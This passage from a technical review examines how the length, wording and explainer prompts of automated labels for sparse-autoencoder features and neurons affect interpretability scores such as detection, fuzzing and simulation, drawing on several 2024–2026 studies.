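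The extra words may not be the only cause, because the two labels also differ in form. Delphi's standard detection prompt describes a label as a feature of text, with "male pronouns" as an example. "The phrase 'so far'" fits that form, but a sentence about what a feature "activates on" does not. A fairer test would use the label "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'", which lists the same alternatives but omits the instructions about individual tokens.

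Other researcher-written labels scored lower because they described something the test doesn't measure. The researchers described the feature related to applications as anticipating the next token, and their label scored 55% in detection. Delphi's label described the input text and scored 85.5%. Even if the researchers were right about the feature's role, their label did little to help the scorer recognize the passages that precede such a token.

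The low scores in the later comparison are more likely due to the kind of label the researchers wrote than to human authorship. When Paulo and colleagues had people label 100 features, the median scores were 0.74 in detection and 0.75 in fuzzing, almost the same as for labels by Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers' labels in the later comparison also had embedding scores nearly as high as delphi's, which suggests that they had identified the right subject matter.

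Short labels can still score poorly. The five-word label "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% in detection and 99% in fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text", also five words, scored 39% and 68% on another feature. Months are rare in random passages, but function words such as "the" and "of" appear in almost all of them, so the scorer has hardly any reason to reject a negative based on the second label.

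### What human readers make of longer labels

Scores from language models might not match people's judgments of a label. Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings for 81 labels on 700 passages, using a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The scale has a step for incomplete labels but none for labels that are too broad or too wordy, so the ratings can't show whether people prefer shorter labels.

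Studies of image models have a similar limit. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowd workers saw the ten images that activated a neuron most strongly and picked the best of four labels for it. They picked the label from the paper's own method more than twice as often as any other. But each label came from a different method, so the labels differed in more than length. A detailed label that fits all ten images could also be picked even if the neuron often fires on other things. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier human studies for using only the strongest inputs, and instead estimates how well a label fits across all inputs.

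*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares short and long labels more closely. It introduces a compact notation for labels, with separate symbols for an exact word, a word in all its forms, and a category of meaning. In a large sample of features, the median label in this notation had 41 characters, compared with 139 for English labels produced with the method of Paulo and colleagues.

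The researchers gave labels for 12 GPT-2 features to 24 AI experts. Each expert saw three labels in English and three in the notation, each for a different feature. For each label, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers ran the phrases through the model and subtracted the activation on the near miss from the highest activation on the other three. A large difference meant the expert had understood what does and doesn't activate the feature. All the labels had detection scores above 75%, and the researchers had checked them for accuracy, so the comparison mostly measured the effect of wording.

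The experts did as well or better with the compact labels on 9 of the 12 features. For a feature that fires on variants of "expected to", the English label added that the phrase often indicates "anticipation or prediction regarding future events". This was true of typical uses, but one expert took it as a condition and offered as a near miss a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase "expected to". The sentence activated the feature strongly.

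The English labels did much better on two features because the labels in the compact notation were too short. One feature fires on days of the week within full sentences. Many experts who saw the compact label, "days of the week", wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label added "indicating specific events", and the experts who saw it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Only about six people saw each version of a label, and Boggust and colleagues intended the study mainly as a source of qualitative insight.

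In their automated tests, however, the longer labels scored higher. Across three SAEs, the long English labels averaged 0.85 to 0.86 in detection and the compact ones 0.79 to 0.81. In fuzzing, the long labels scored 0.05 to 0.09 higher. A third set, English labels with a median of 55 characters, scored 0.77 to 0.79 in detection. The difference between the long and compact labels nearly vanished in a test that is closer to measuring precision, where a model writes new text from the label and the researchers check whether that text activates the feature. This would make sense if the compact labels were somewhat too narrow, because detection penalizes missed cases heavily.

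The labels here differed in more than length too. The explainer saw 20 examples for each long English label, 10 for each compact one and 5 for each short English one. The scorer also had to learn the notation from a brief description, and Boggust and colleagues found that models sometimes misread it.

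## Experiments that limit the number of words

The labels compared so far came from different writers, prompts or notations, so their content changed along with their length. Experiments with a word limit keep the explainer, passages and scorer the same and change only the instruction about length. A shorter label still usually contains less information, because the explainer has to leave something out. Two papers from 2026 each include such an experiment in an appendix, as a check on another result.

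### A limit of ten words

Van der Ben and colleagues studied how much interpretability scores depend on pipeline choices, including the choice of explainer. They compared two small commercial models as explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer labels, which could have affected the comparison, so they repeated it with both explainers limited to ten words per label.

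The experiment used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B. The researchers aimed for about 250 features per condition and used only features that fired at least once in 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. For each feature, the explainer received the ten passages that activated it most strongly, or fewer if it fired in fewer than ten. The researchers told the explainer to answer "in 1-2 sentences" in the usual prompt and "in at most 10 words" in the limited prompt. Gemini Flash scored every label.

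According to the paper's text, the word limit lowered simulation and detection scores for both explainers on Apertus-8B but had little effect on Pythia-160M. According to the figure caption, simulation scores dropped, but the effect on detection and fuzzing was minimal. The drop in simulation scores is therefore the only one that appears in both descriptions. The paper plots the averages without printing their values, so the size of each change is uncertain.

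The paper also gives no word counts, so it is unclear how much shorter the labels became. The printed system prompt specifies one or two sentences, so if it stayed the same, the explainer in the limited condition had two conflicting instructions. Many labels may have been under ten words anyway. One printed label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", has seven. Another has 17 words and describes source code comments about computer viruses, "often including their names, authors, or technical details". Without that last phrase it would have nine words and mean almost the same thing. A ten-word limit can lower the score only when the explainer has to leave out something the scorer was using.

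The two conditions may also have covered different features. The paper's tables of computing costs list two explainer runs per model, "w=5" and "w=10", without defining w. The second is probably the ten-word condition, although "w=5" doesn't fit a run with no limit. On Apertus-8B, the first run made 1,780 calls to a language model and the second made 2,550. Each feature had two labels, and each label took one call to write and four to score (the paper added a fourth test to the three common ones), so a feature should need about ten calls. That implies about 178 features in the first run and 255 in the second. On Pythia-160M the counts are much closer, at 249 and 267. The paper reports a drop only for Apertus-8B, where the counts differed most, so the change of features could explain part of the drop.

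Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that fuzzing may be the test least sensitive to detail in a label, but their own fuzzing scores were too close to chance (0.5) to show this. In the main explainer comparison, the scores averaged about 0.52 on Apertus-8B and 0.55 on Pythia-160M, so even labels with no useful content would have lowered these averages by only 0.02 to 0.05. The median fuzzing score in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues was 0.76, so the same word limit could have lowered scores much more there.

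The detection test used only ten activating and ten random passages per feature, so with yes-or-no answers, one changed answer moves a feature's score by 0.05. The paper describes the test passages as held out, but it defines both the explainer's passages and the activating test passages as the ten that activate the feature most strongly, so they may have been the same passages. If so, longer labels had an advantage, because they had room for details that only those ten passages share.

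The small effect on Pythia-160M is therefore weak evidence that ten words are enough. A score can also stay the same because the scorer didn't need the label. Chen found that scorers can answer some test items without reading it.

### Longer labels from a different explainer

The paper does print the averages for its main comparison of the two explainers:

| Model and explainer | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
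|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Gemini Flash | 0.740 | 0.643 | 0.555 |
| Pythia-160M, GPT-4o-mini | 0.753 | 0.637 | 0.550 |
| Apertus-8B, Gemini Flash | 0.672 | 0.617 | 0.520 |
| Apertus-8B, GPT-4o-mini | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.525 |

GPT-4o-mini, which wrote longer labels, scored higher than Gemini Flash in simulation, by 0.013 on Pythia-160M and 0.037 on Apertus-8B. In the other two tests the differences were 0.006 or less, favoring Gemini Flash on one model and GPT-4o-mini on the other. The standard errors of the simulation differences, estimated roughly from the printed spreads, are about 0.01 on Pythia-160M and a little under 0.02 on Apertus-8B. The Pythia-160M difference could therefore easily be chance, while the Apertus-8B difference is about twice its standard error.

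Even if the second difference is real, length may not be the cause. GPT-4o-mini may notice different patterns in the passages, or describe them in words that suit the scorer better. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how similar labels were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Labels the two explainers wrote for the same feature averaged 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for rewordings of a single label. The explainers' labels therefore differed in content as well as length.

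The ten-word condition could have helped distinguish between these explanations. If GPT-4o-mini's higher simulation scores came from its extra words, the limit should have lowered its scores more than Gemini Flash's and closed the gap, whereas some of the gap should have remained if the higher scores came from better observations. The only result given in the text is that both explainers scored lower on Apertus-8B.

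### How much scores vary for other reasons

A drop after shortening means little if scores change just as much when length stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

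Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores when some condition changes, such as the wording of its label. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score under every wording, and 0.5 if the two variances are equal. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score under one wording gives almost no information about its score under another. Estimates from a sample can fall slightly below 0. The paper treats an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and anything under 0.5 as poor.

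To test wording, the researchers had Gemini Flash rephrase each label three times without changing its meaning, and then scored all four versions on the same passages. They also calculated the ICC for a change of explainer and for five random draws of passages:

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
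| | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Draw of passages | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Simulation and detection scores usually change little when a label is reworded, which suggests that they depend more on the label's meaning than on its exact words. But on Pythia-160M, simulation scores had a standard deviation of about 0.31 across features, which with an ICC of 0.86 implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 between wordings of the same label. If one feature's simulation score falls by 0.1 after its label is shortened, the drop might therefore come from the change in wording rather than the shorter length.

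Averages over many features vary less, but rewording can change them too. On Pythia-160M, the original labels averaged 0.670 in simulation, while the three sets of paraphrases averaged between 0.634 and 0.649. That drop is about as large as GPT-4o-mini's lead on Apertus-8B. On Apertus-8B, the paraphrases averaged between 0.482 and 0.501, compared with 0.492 for the original labels.

The paper concludes from the low ICC for fuzzing that fuzzing responds to surface wording, but the ICC also falls when features' scores hardly differ. Most fuzzing scores were close to 0.5, so one or two changed answers are enough to reorder the features. The average fuzzing score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.563 and 0.567 across all four wordings.

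Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have used words that it processes in the same way as the original wording. The researchers repeated the test with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini and got similar values: 0.80 for simulation, 0.87 for detection and 0.33 for fuzzing.

These paraphrases come close to testing length alone. The prompt fixed the meaning but let the vocabulary and sentence structure vary, so some versions were probably longer than others. Comparing the scores of the longest and shortest versions of each label would show the effect of extra words when the meaning stays the same, but the paper doesn't report the lengths of the versions.

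### Random draws of passages

The researchers made five draws per feature, each time picking ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly. The explainer wrote a label from these ten, and the scorer tested it. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124. Average detection scores stayed between 0.611 and 0.629, and fuzzing scores between 0.534 and 0.543.

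Changes in the labels can't explain most of this noise. For the feature labeled "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", the paper prints exactly that label for three of the five draws. Those three draws had simulation scores of 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for testing.

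The averages on Apertus-8B, in the same order, were 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128, so they rose and fell almost exactly as they did on Pythia-160M. The averages cover 239 features on one model and 159 on the other, and chance differences between features should move them by only a few hundredths. Something common to both models must have changed from draw to draw. It could be the random seed, if the seed also determined which passages the scorer received or in what order, but the paper doesn't discuss the pattern.

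If a researcher tested long labels on one random draw of passages and short labels on another, changing the passages alone could move the average simulation score by more than 0.6. Using the same passages for both should cancel most of this noise. The ten-word experiment used the passages that activated each feature most strongly, which don't depend on a random draw, but it chose the passages without activation at random.

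Runs described in the same way also gave different results. In four of the experiments, one condition has Gemini Flash label features of the same type of SAE from Pile passages, with no word limit. On Apertus-8B, the average simulation scores in these conditions were 0.492, 0.508, 0.532 and 0.672. The highest score comes from the explainer comparison. It is too far from the others to be due to chance in which features were sampled, so it probably reflects an undocumented difference between the runs. A similar difference between the unrestricted run and the ten-word run could be mistaken for an effect of length.

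### What the simulation prompt asked for

The paper describes simulation as the usual token-level test, but the prompt in its appendix has the scorer give each of several texts a single number from 0 to 10. If the researchers used this prompt, their simulation score measures how well a label predicts how strongly a feature activates on whole passages, so it is closer to a graded version of detection.

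If lost words caused the drop on Apertus-8B, they would have to be words that helped the scorer tell which passages activate the feature, or how strongly, because the test uses one number per text. In a token-level test, a ten-word limit could also lower the score by removing words that describe where in a passage the feature fires, but those words would hardly matter here.

It might also explain some of the noise. Ten passages of 32 tokens give 320 pairs of predicted and true activations to correlate, but only ten pairs if each passage gets a single number. A correlation over so few pairs can change a lot when one or two passages change.

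### Limits of 15, 30 and 60 words

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested longer limits. In their main experiments, they asked for labels of at most 15 words and found that the quarter of features with the highest "dominance", a feature's average share of the total activation, scored worse than the rest. The short limit could have caused this if dominant features need longer descriptions, so Zhang and Wang relabeled 2,240 features from 28 SAEs with limits of 15, 30 and 60 words. They also capped the explainer's output at 40, 80 and 160 tokens.

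Their score is the percentage of questions in which the scorer puts all three examples in the right order. For each question, the scorer receives the label and one example each from the low, middle and high part of the feature's activation range, and ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give about 17%, because three examples have six possible orders. This score is not one of the three common ones.

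| Word limit | Actual average length | Correct rankings | Dominant features compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 words | 57.3% | −4.5 points |
| 30 | 29.3 words | 58.9% | −4.1 points |
| 60 | 35.5 words | 60.2% | −4.8 points |

Explainers follow word limits only loosely. The average label was 1.5 times the limit when the limit was 15 words, and little more than half the limit when it was 60. Quadrupling the limit therefore added only 12 words to the average label. The labels in the ten-word experiment may also have often exceeded ten words.

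The score rose by 2.9 points from the shortest labels to the longest, which Zhang and Wang call a modest general benefit. They don't give a confidence interval for this rise, but their intervals for the difference in gain between the dominant features and the others extend about two points either way. If features respond independently, the interval for the average over all features should be about half as wide. In that case, the full rise is probably real, but the separate steps of 1.6 and 1.2 points are less certain.

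Part of the rise may come from the token caps. Forty tokens is about 30 English words, and labels in the shortest condition averaged 23 words, so some probably reached the cap and were cut off mid-phrase. Raising the cap would fix these labels even if extra detail did not improve the others.

Dominant features gained no more from longer labels than other features. Compared with the 15-word limit, the gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.5 points at 30 words and widened by 0.2 points at 60, and both intervals include zero. This counts against the idea that features with low scores mainly need more words. If the explainer has identified only one of a polysemantic feature's patterns, a higher limit lets it describe that pattern at greater length.

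When Zhang and Wang raised the word limit for a fixed set of features, labels became longer and scores went up. Comparing different features in the same paper gives a misleading picture of the effect of length, because the lower-scoring features had longer labels. Among the dominant features, labels averaged 22.3 words for high-scoring features and 23.9 for low-scoring ones. Among the least dominant quarter, the averages were 22.1 and 23.3. As with the eight labels from Paulo and colleagues, an unclear pattern probably causes both the longer label and the lower score.

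The rise of 2.9 points may not carry over to detection or fuzzing, because describing how strongly a feature fires can also raise a label's score in a ranking test. Zhang and Wang showed this with 80 artificial features that fired strongly in one context, moderately in another and not at all in a third. For each feature they wrote a correct label and one of similar length that swapped the strong and moderate contexts. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features in the ranking test. It scored higher for 67 when the scorer had to predict the size of the activation, and for at most 22 in the yes-or-no tests, which included a version of fuzzing. Both labels are right about where the feature fires, so a yes-or-no test can barely distinguish them. If explainers use a higher word limit to describe strength, their labels could score higher in the ranking test but no higher in detection.

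The limits in these two experiments cover a range that other researchers use. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* sets a limit of 20 words, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* sets a limit of one sentence and 120 tokens.

### Separating words from information

Another way to set the length of a label is to add concepts only when they improve the score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) does this for neurons in image models. Its method adds a concept to a description only if the correlation between predicted and true activations, on separate validation data, rises by more than 0.02. Lowering that threshold gives longer descriptions. Because the method keeps only concepts that raise the validation score, it avoids adding words that contribute nothing, but it can't show whether length helps in general.

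Neurons in vision transformers, a type of image model, got especially short descriptions. According to the paper, this is because most of these neurons are either very easy or nearly impossible to interpret. One concept is enough to describe an easy neuron, and adding more concepts doesn't help with a nearly impossible one. Descriptions of the same length can therefore have very different scores.

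Neither word-limit experiment separates the number of words from the amount of information. *When More Words Say Less* (2026), a study of how to evaluate image descriptions, does separate them. In that study, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a caption in more words without adding information. It also combined all the information from five captions of the same image into one description, which increased both the length and the amount of information.

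The same design would work for feature labels. A researcher could take a label such as "names of weekdays" and have a model write a wordier version with the same meaning. An explainer would write a third version, about as long as the wordier one, that adds new information from the activating passages. The same scorer would test all three on the same passages. If the wordier version scored lower than the original, the extra words would be making the label harder to apply. Any difference between the two long versions would come mostly from the added information.

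## How explainer prompts and example choice shape labels

Apart from any word limit, an explainer's prompt affects what kind of label it writes, and the example passages affect which patterns it can find. Changing the prompt or the passages usually changes both the content and the length of the labels, so the experiments below rarely show how much of a difference in scores comes from length.

### Instructions about length

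Paulo and colleagues set no word limit in their prompt, but they tell the explainer to keep its labels "short and concise", to summarize patterns instead of focusing on example tokens, and not to "make lists of possible interpretations". They also ask for a label that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns", which encourages more detail. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, followed the instructions loosely. The eight labels discussed earlier were up to 29 words long, and one of them ended with four example tokens.

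The rule against lists could lower scores for polysemantic features. If a feature fires on the names of weekdays and fish, an accurate label has to join two unrelated meanings with "or", and an explainer may treat that as a forbidden list.

Paulo and colleagues use a different prompt for features that they describe by their effect on the model's output. In it, they request "a short summary" and include the one-word sample label "numbers", which probably leads to much shorter labels. Length also directly affects these labels' scores. Unlike the three common tests, this scoring method measures how much a label's log-probability increases when a language model has just read text produced with the feature artificially strengthened, compared with ordinary text. A label's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each extra word that the altered text makes more likely raises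 the score.

Three other groups select or train their explainers using a score or a filter. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labeled every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained an explainer to write labels from which another model can produce strongly activating text. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained one on filtered labels from Neuronpedia and capped its output at 15 tokens. Token counts and printed examples give a rough idea of how long the labels are:

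| Source of the labels | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, first version | About 22 words | Average of 29.9 tokens |
| Paulo and colleagues | 9 to 29 words | Eight printed labels |
| Choi and colleagues | About 20 words | Estimated average of 26 tokens |
| He and colleagues | 13 to 30 words | Six printed labels |
| Neuronpedia, same six features | 5 to 11 words | Printed by He and colleagues |
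| Meng and colleagues | 1 to 5 words | Eight printed labels |
| Neuronpedia, same eight features | 2 to 6 words | Printed by Meng and colleagues |

The estimate for Choi and colleagues comes from their cost figures. They used 595 million output tokens to generate 25 labels for each direction, positive and negative, of 458,752 neurons, or about 26 tokens per label. The printed examples are small samples, mostly chosen by the researchers to illustrate a contrast, so the real averages could differ.

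Neuronpedia's labels are short in both samples. According to He and colleagues, the site's method builds on one from a 2023 project in which OpenAI looked only for short labels. A four-word label has little room for the narrowing clause and list of examples that can fit in a 20-word label. Differences between the scores of Neuronpedia's and delphi's labels may therefore reflect the style of label as well as the set of features.

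### The format of the passages

In OpenAI's 2023 pipeline, the explainer received each passage as a list of tokens, one per line, each with its activation. Using both automated and human evaluations, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that a more natural format significantly improved the labels and greatly reduced the computation needed. Paulo and colleagues adopted a similar format, with brackets around the active tokens.

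Choi and colleagues later found that labels written from the token lists had lower simulation scores than labels written from marked text, both with a scorer trained for the task and with an ordinary language model. They think the numbers in the lists break up the text and make it harder for the explainer to read.

Once the active tokens are marked, giving the explainer their exact activations improves label scores only slightly. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection when the explainer received the activations, and 0.75 and 0.73 when it didn't. Neither group reports how long the labels were in each format, so it's unclear whether better formatting changed their length.

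### Strong passages or the whole range

The choice of passages has a clearer effect. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer either the passages that activate a feature most strongly, a random sample of all activating passages, or equal numbers from each part of the activation range. These are the median scores:

| Passages for the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
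| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from the passages where the feature activated most strongly were more specific. They helped the scorer reject passages where the feature was inactive, but the scorer missed more of the weaker activations. According to the formulas, this trade-off lowers the score when the negatives are random. The embedding test reverses the ranking, perhaps because a specific label has a clearer subject.

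The averages hide large differences in both directions. Paulo and colleagues print two labels for each of two features, including the pair of "buffer" labels mentioned earlier:

| Feature and passages | Label describes | Words | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer", strongest | Things that separate or protect | 32 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer", whole range | The same, or "buff" and "Buffy" | 29 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
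| Food, strongest | Food, eating and leftovers | 38 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food, whole range | Tokens near prepositions and articles | 22 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the "buffer" feature, the wider sample revealed a second group of words. If the scorer rejected nearly all of the random negatives with either label, the detection scores imply that adding an alternative clause raised the hit rate from about 0.48 to 0.86. The label with the added clause nearly breaks the rule against lists.

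For the food feature, the explainer produced a label about prepositions and articles when it was given the wider mix of passages. Those words appear in almost every passage, so the label gave the scorer no good basis for rejecting any. The label from the strongest passages scored 0.89 on detection, which requires finding at least 78% of the true cases. The weaker passages therefore mostly fit the food pattern too, even though the explainer didn't identify it from the mix.

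Paulo and colleagues describe labels written from the strongest passages as more concise, but in both of these pairs that label is the longer one. It scores much lower for "buffer" and much higher for food, and in both cases the label's content explains the difference in score.

EleutherAI had earlier found the same average pattern with features from GPT-2. It compared the 10, 20 or 40 strongest passages with samples from the top 200, samples from the whole range, and a mixture. Labels from only the strongest passages scored lower than labels from the whole range, which EleutherAI says makes sense because the test passages also came from the whole range.

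The ranking could therefore change with a different test. Paulo and colleagues say that labels made from the strongest passages would not look weak if scoring used only strongly activating passages. Several pipelines score this way, including the one by van der Ben and colleagues. In such a test, the "buffer" label might score just as well without the extra clause about "Buffy".

### More passages, and passages that don't activate the feature

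Giving the explainer more passages raised scores, up to 40 passages. With 10 passages, the median label scored 0.73 in fuzzing and 0.71 in detection. These scores rose to 0.74 and 0.72 with 20 passages and to 0.76 and 0.74 with 40, then fell to 0.75 and 0.73 with 60. Paulo and colleagues, who ran the tests, used a little over 500 features, so the standard error of each median is roughly 0.01. The rise from 10 to 40 passages is probably real, but the drop at 60 could easily be chance.

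Showing the explainer more passages can make its label longer or shorter. The passages can reveal another group of words, so the explainer adds a clause to cover it, or they can show that a detail in the first few passages was a coincidence, so the explainer drops the clause that narrowed the label to it. Both changes make the label broader. The scores don't show which change happened more often.

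The explainer receives only passages that activate the feature, not similar ones that leave it inactive, so it can't check whether a label is too broad. For the "don't stop" neuron, every passage would contain a negation, but they wouldn't show whether the negation matters. The neuron might fire on any "stop", with the negation there only because the phrase is common. The instruction to be concise also favors leaving the negation out. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the labels, which raised scores.

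### Reasoning step by step

An explainer can also write out its reasoning before it gives a label. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, it lists up to five of the marked words, describes what the passages share, and then forms a hypothesis. With this step, the median scores were 0.76 in fuzzing, 0.73 in detection and 0.65 in embedding, compared with 0.76, 0.74 and 0.68 in the standard set-up. Paulo and colleagues left the step out of their main experiments because it took much more time and computing power without a significant improvement.

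The worked example in their prompt shows how reasoning can lengthen a label. It uses the three passages with idioms such as "over the moon". The reasoning first identifies the marked phrases as common idioms. A second check for missed patterns then adds that the passages all convey positive sentiment, and the final label includes this as a narrowing clause. If the feature also fires on negative idioms, the clause makes the scorer miss them.

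EleutherAI saw a related problem in its first version, where step-by-step reasoning led the explainer to "overthink" and focus on irrelevant information, producing vague labels. That prompt also had the explainer consider which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to output, so it added information as well as reasoning. EleutherAI suggested that the explainer's size, or the compression used to run it with less compute, might be partly responsible.

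In tests by Choi and colleagues, simulation scores fell when the explainer used reasoning. They suspect that reasoning made the candidate labels more alike, so the best one was worse. They give the same explanation for why one sample label in the prompt worked better than several. However, one sample label also worked better when they generated only one candidate per neuron, where variety among candidates can't help. Several sample labels may also encourage the explainer to copy their style or length, but the experiment didn't test this.

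### Labels selected by simulation score

Choi and colleagues used a method close to a controlled comparison of labels. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 50 candidate labels from varying sets of 10 to 20 strongly activating passages. A scorer then tested all the candidates on the same 25 new passages, the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly and 5 random ones. The researchers trained a new explainer on the highest-scoring labels and repeated the selection with it.

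They print five candidates for one neuron, which fires on fragments such as "ab" in "stab":

| What the candidate describes | Words | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Word fragments, with a list of seven | 9 | 0.86 |
| Capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 8 | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or quality, with three examples | 15 | 0.08 |
| Delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 13 | 0.04 |
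| Technical information or official documentation | 9 | 0.01 |

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring labels are both nine words long. The highest-scoring label consists almost entirely of examples, which suits simulation because the scorer has to find the exact tokens. Paulo and colleagues discourage such labels in their prompt, so an explainer that followed the prompt might never have produced this one.

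Examples in a label help only if they match what activates the neuron. For a neuron that fires on terms from reinforcement learning, a human expert wrote a label with seven examples, including "efficiency" and "outcome measures", which scored 0.74. The automated label had three examples, was five words shorter, and scored 0.83. The scorer may have marked some of the expert's extra examples as active where the neuron was inactive, although the two labels also differ in other ways.

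On 100 neurons, automated labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's labels. The expert wrote about three candidates per neuron, while the software wrote 25. The scorer had also been trained on labels similar to the automated ones, so it may have applied their wording better. With an ordinary language model as the scorer, the averages were 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's.

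The new explainer needed 50 candidates to reach a score that would have taken the original about 150. It had therefore learned something about what makes a label score well, and length could be part of it. Comparing the word counts of winning and losing candidates would test whether length matters, because they share the same neuron, scorer and passages. Choi and colleagues report only total token counts, not separate counts for winning and losing candidates.

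The five random passages are meant to penalize broad labels, but they do this poorly, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The inactive tokens in the 20 strong passages do this better. Selecting labels by this score therefore rewards details about which token activates the neuron, but hardly rewards details about which contexts don't activate it. Choi and colleagues noticed this gap when they used the labels in practice, finding that precise descriptions were important for steering a model and that this called for a score based on precision.

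### A second opinion on those labels

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same labels with other measures. Clarity measures whether a model can use the label to write text that activates the feature. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, where the AUC compares activations on the new text with activations on random text. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural passages, which a judge model sorts by whether they fit the label. Purity is the average precision on those passages. It falls when the feature also fires strongly on text outside the label, so it is closer to the label's recall than to its precision.

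One of their examples, which resembles the "don't stop" neuron, is a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled just "belt". The label scores low on clarity because most text about belts doesn't activate the feature. It scores high on responsiveness and purity, probably because strongly activating natural passages contain the word "belt" and other passages rarely do. Adding the rest of the expression to the label would raise clarity but barely affect the other two scores.

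Many of the labels from Choi and colleagues had high simulation scores but low purity. Puri and colleagues found that the tenth of features with the highest simulation scores had slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than average but lower purity. This would make sense if the labels describe the pattern in the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and leave out its other patterns, which would need an alternative clause.

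Puri and colleagues also wrote their own labels for these neurons, which scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. The researchers attribute the difference to the other explainer's training on labels selected by simulation score. The prompt could also matter, because they had improved theirs by using their own measures to find faults in labels. The comparison changed the explainer, the prompt and the selection method together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The scores also don't show whether their labels were longer.

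### Labels trained on generated text

He and colleagues used activations themselves as the reward. Their explainer receives a feature's decoder entry as an input instead of passages. It first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then wrote several candidates for each new feature, another model wrote texts from each candidate, and the researchers recorded the highest activation that any of those texts produced:

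$$s(e) = \max_{t} a_t$$

Here $e$ is the label and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The explainer was trained to prefer the highest-scoring candidate over one with a clearly lower score, and the process was then repeated with new candidates.

The labels they print became longer and more specific at each stage. Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from the label that activate the feature:

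| Stage | Ship feature | Generative accuracy | HTML feature | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Neuronpedia | 7 words | 0.0 | 5 words | 0.0 |
| After one round | 14 words | 0.8 | 10 words | 0.0 |
| After two rounds | 17 words | 1.0 | 14 words | 1.0 |

The HTML feature fires on the tags for superscript text. After one round, the explainer had doubled the length of its label by adding an incorrect clause about table footnotes, and accuracy stayed at zero. The 14-word label succeeds because it names the right tags, and the two-word label "superscript tags" might have worked as well.

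This reward has nearly the opposite bias to detection. It doesn't measure whether the feature also fires on text outside the label, so a label can be far too narrow without lowering the reward. One of their labels describes film titles that contain the word "Hates". If the feature actually fired on "Hates" in any sentence, texts that match the label would still activate it, and the label would get the full reward. In detection, a scorer using that label would miss every case outside film titles.

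The reward also favors lists, because it counts only the best text. Suppose a label names five possible triggers, only one of which is real, and the other model writes one text about each. Only the text about the real trigger activates the feature, but the label gets the same reward as one that names only that trigger. Generative accuracy would be low for this label, since only one text in five succeeds, but the explainer isn't trained on that measure.

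The results fit this preference for detail. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of training raised generative accuracy by 26 points. On a measure of how often unrelated features have similar labels, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 15.9%, its labels from Claude 6.7%, and those of He and colleagues 3.7%. Their labels would therefore probably do well on the stricter score that compares similar features. They don't report simulation, detection or fuzzing scores, so the effect on these three common scores is unknown.

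### Labels trained on filtered examples

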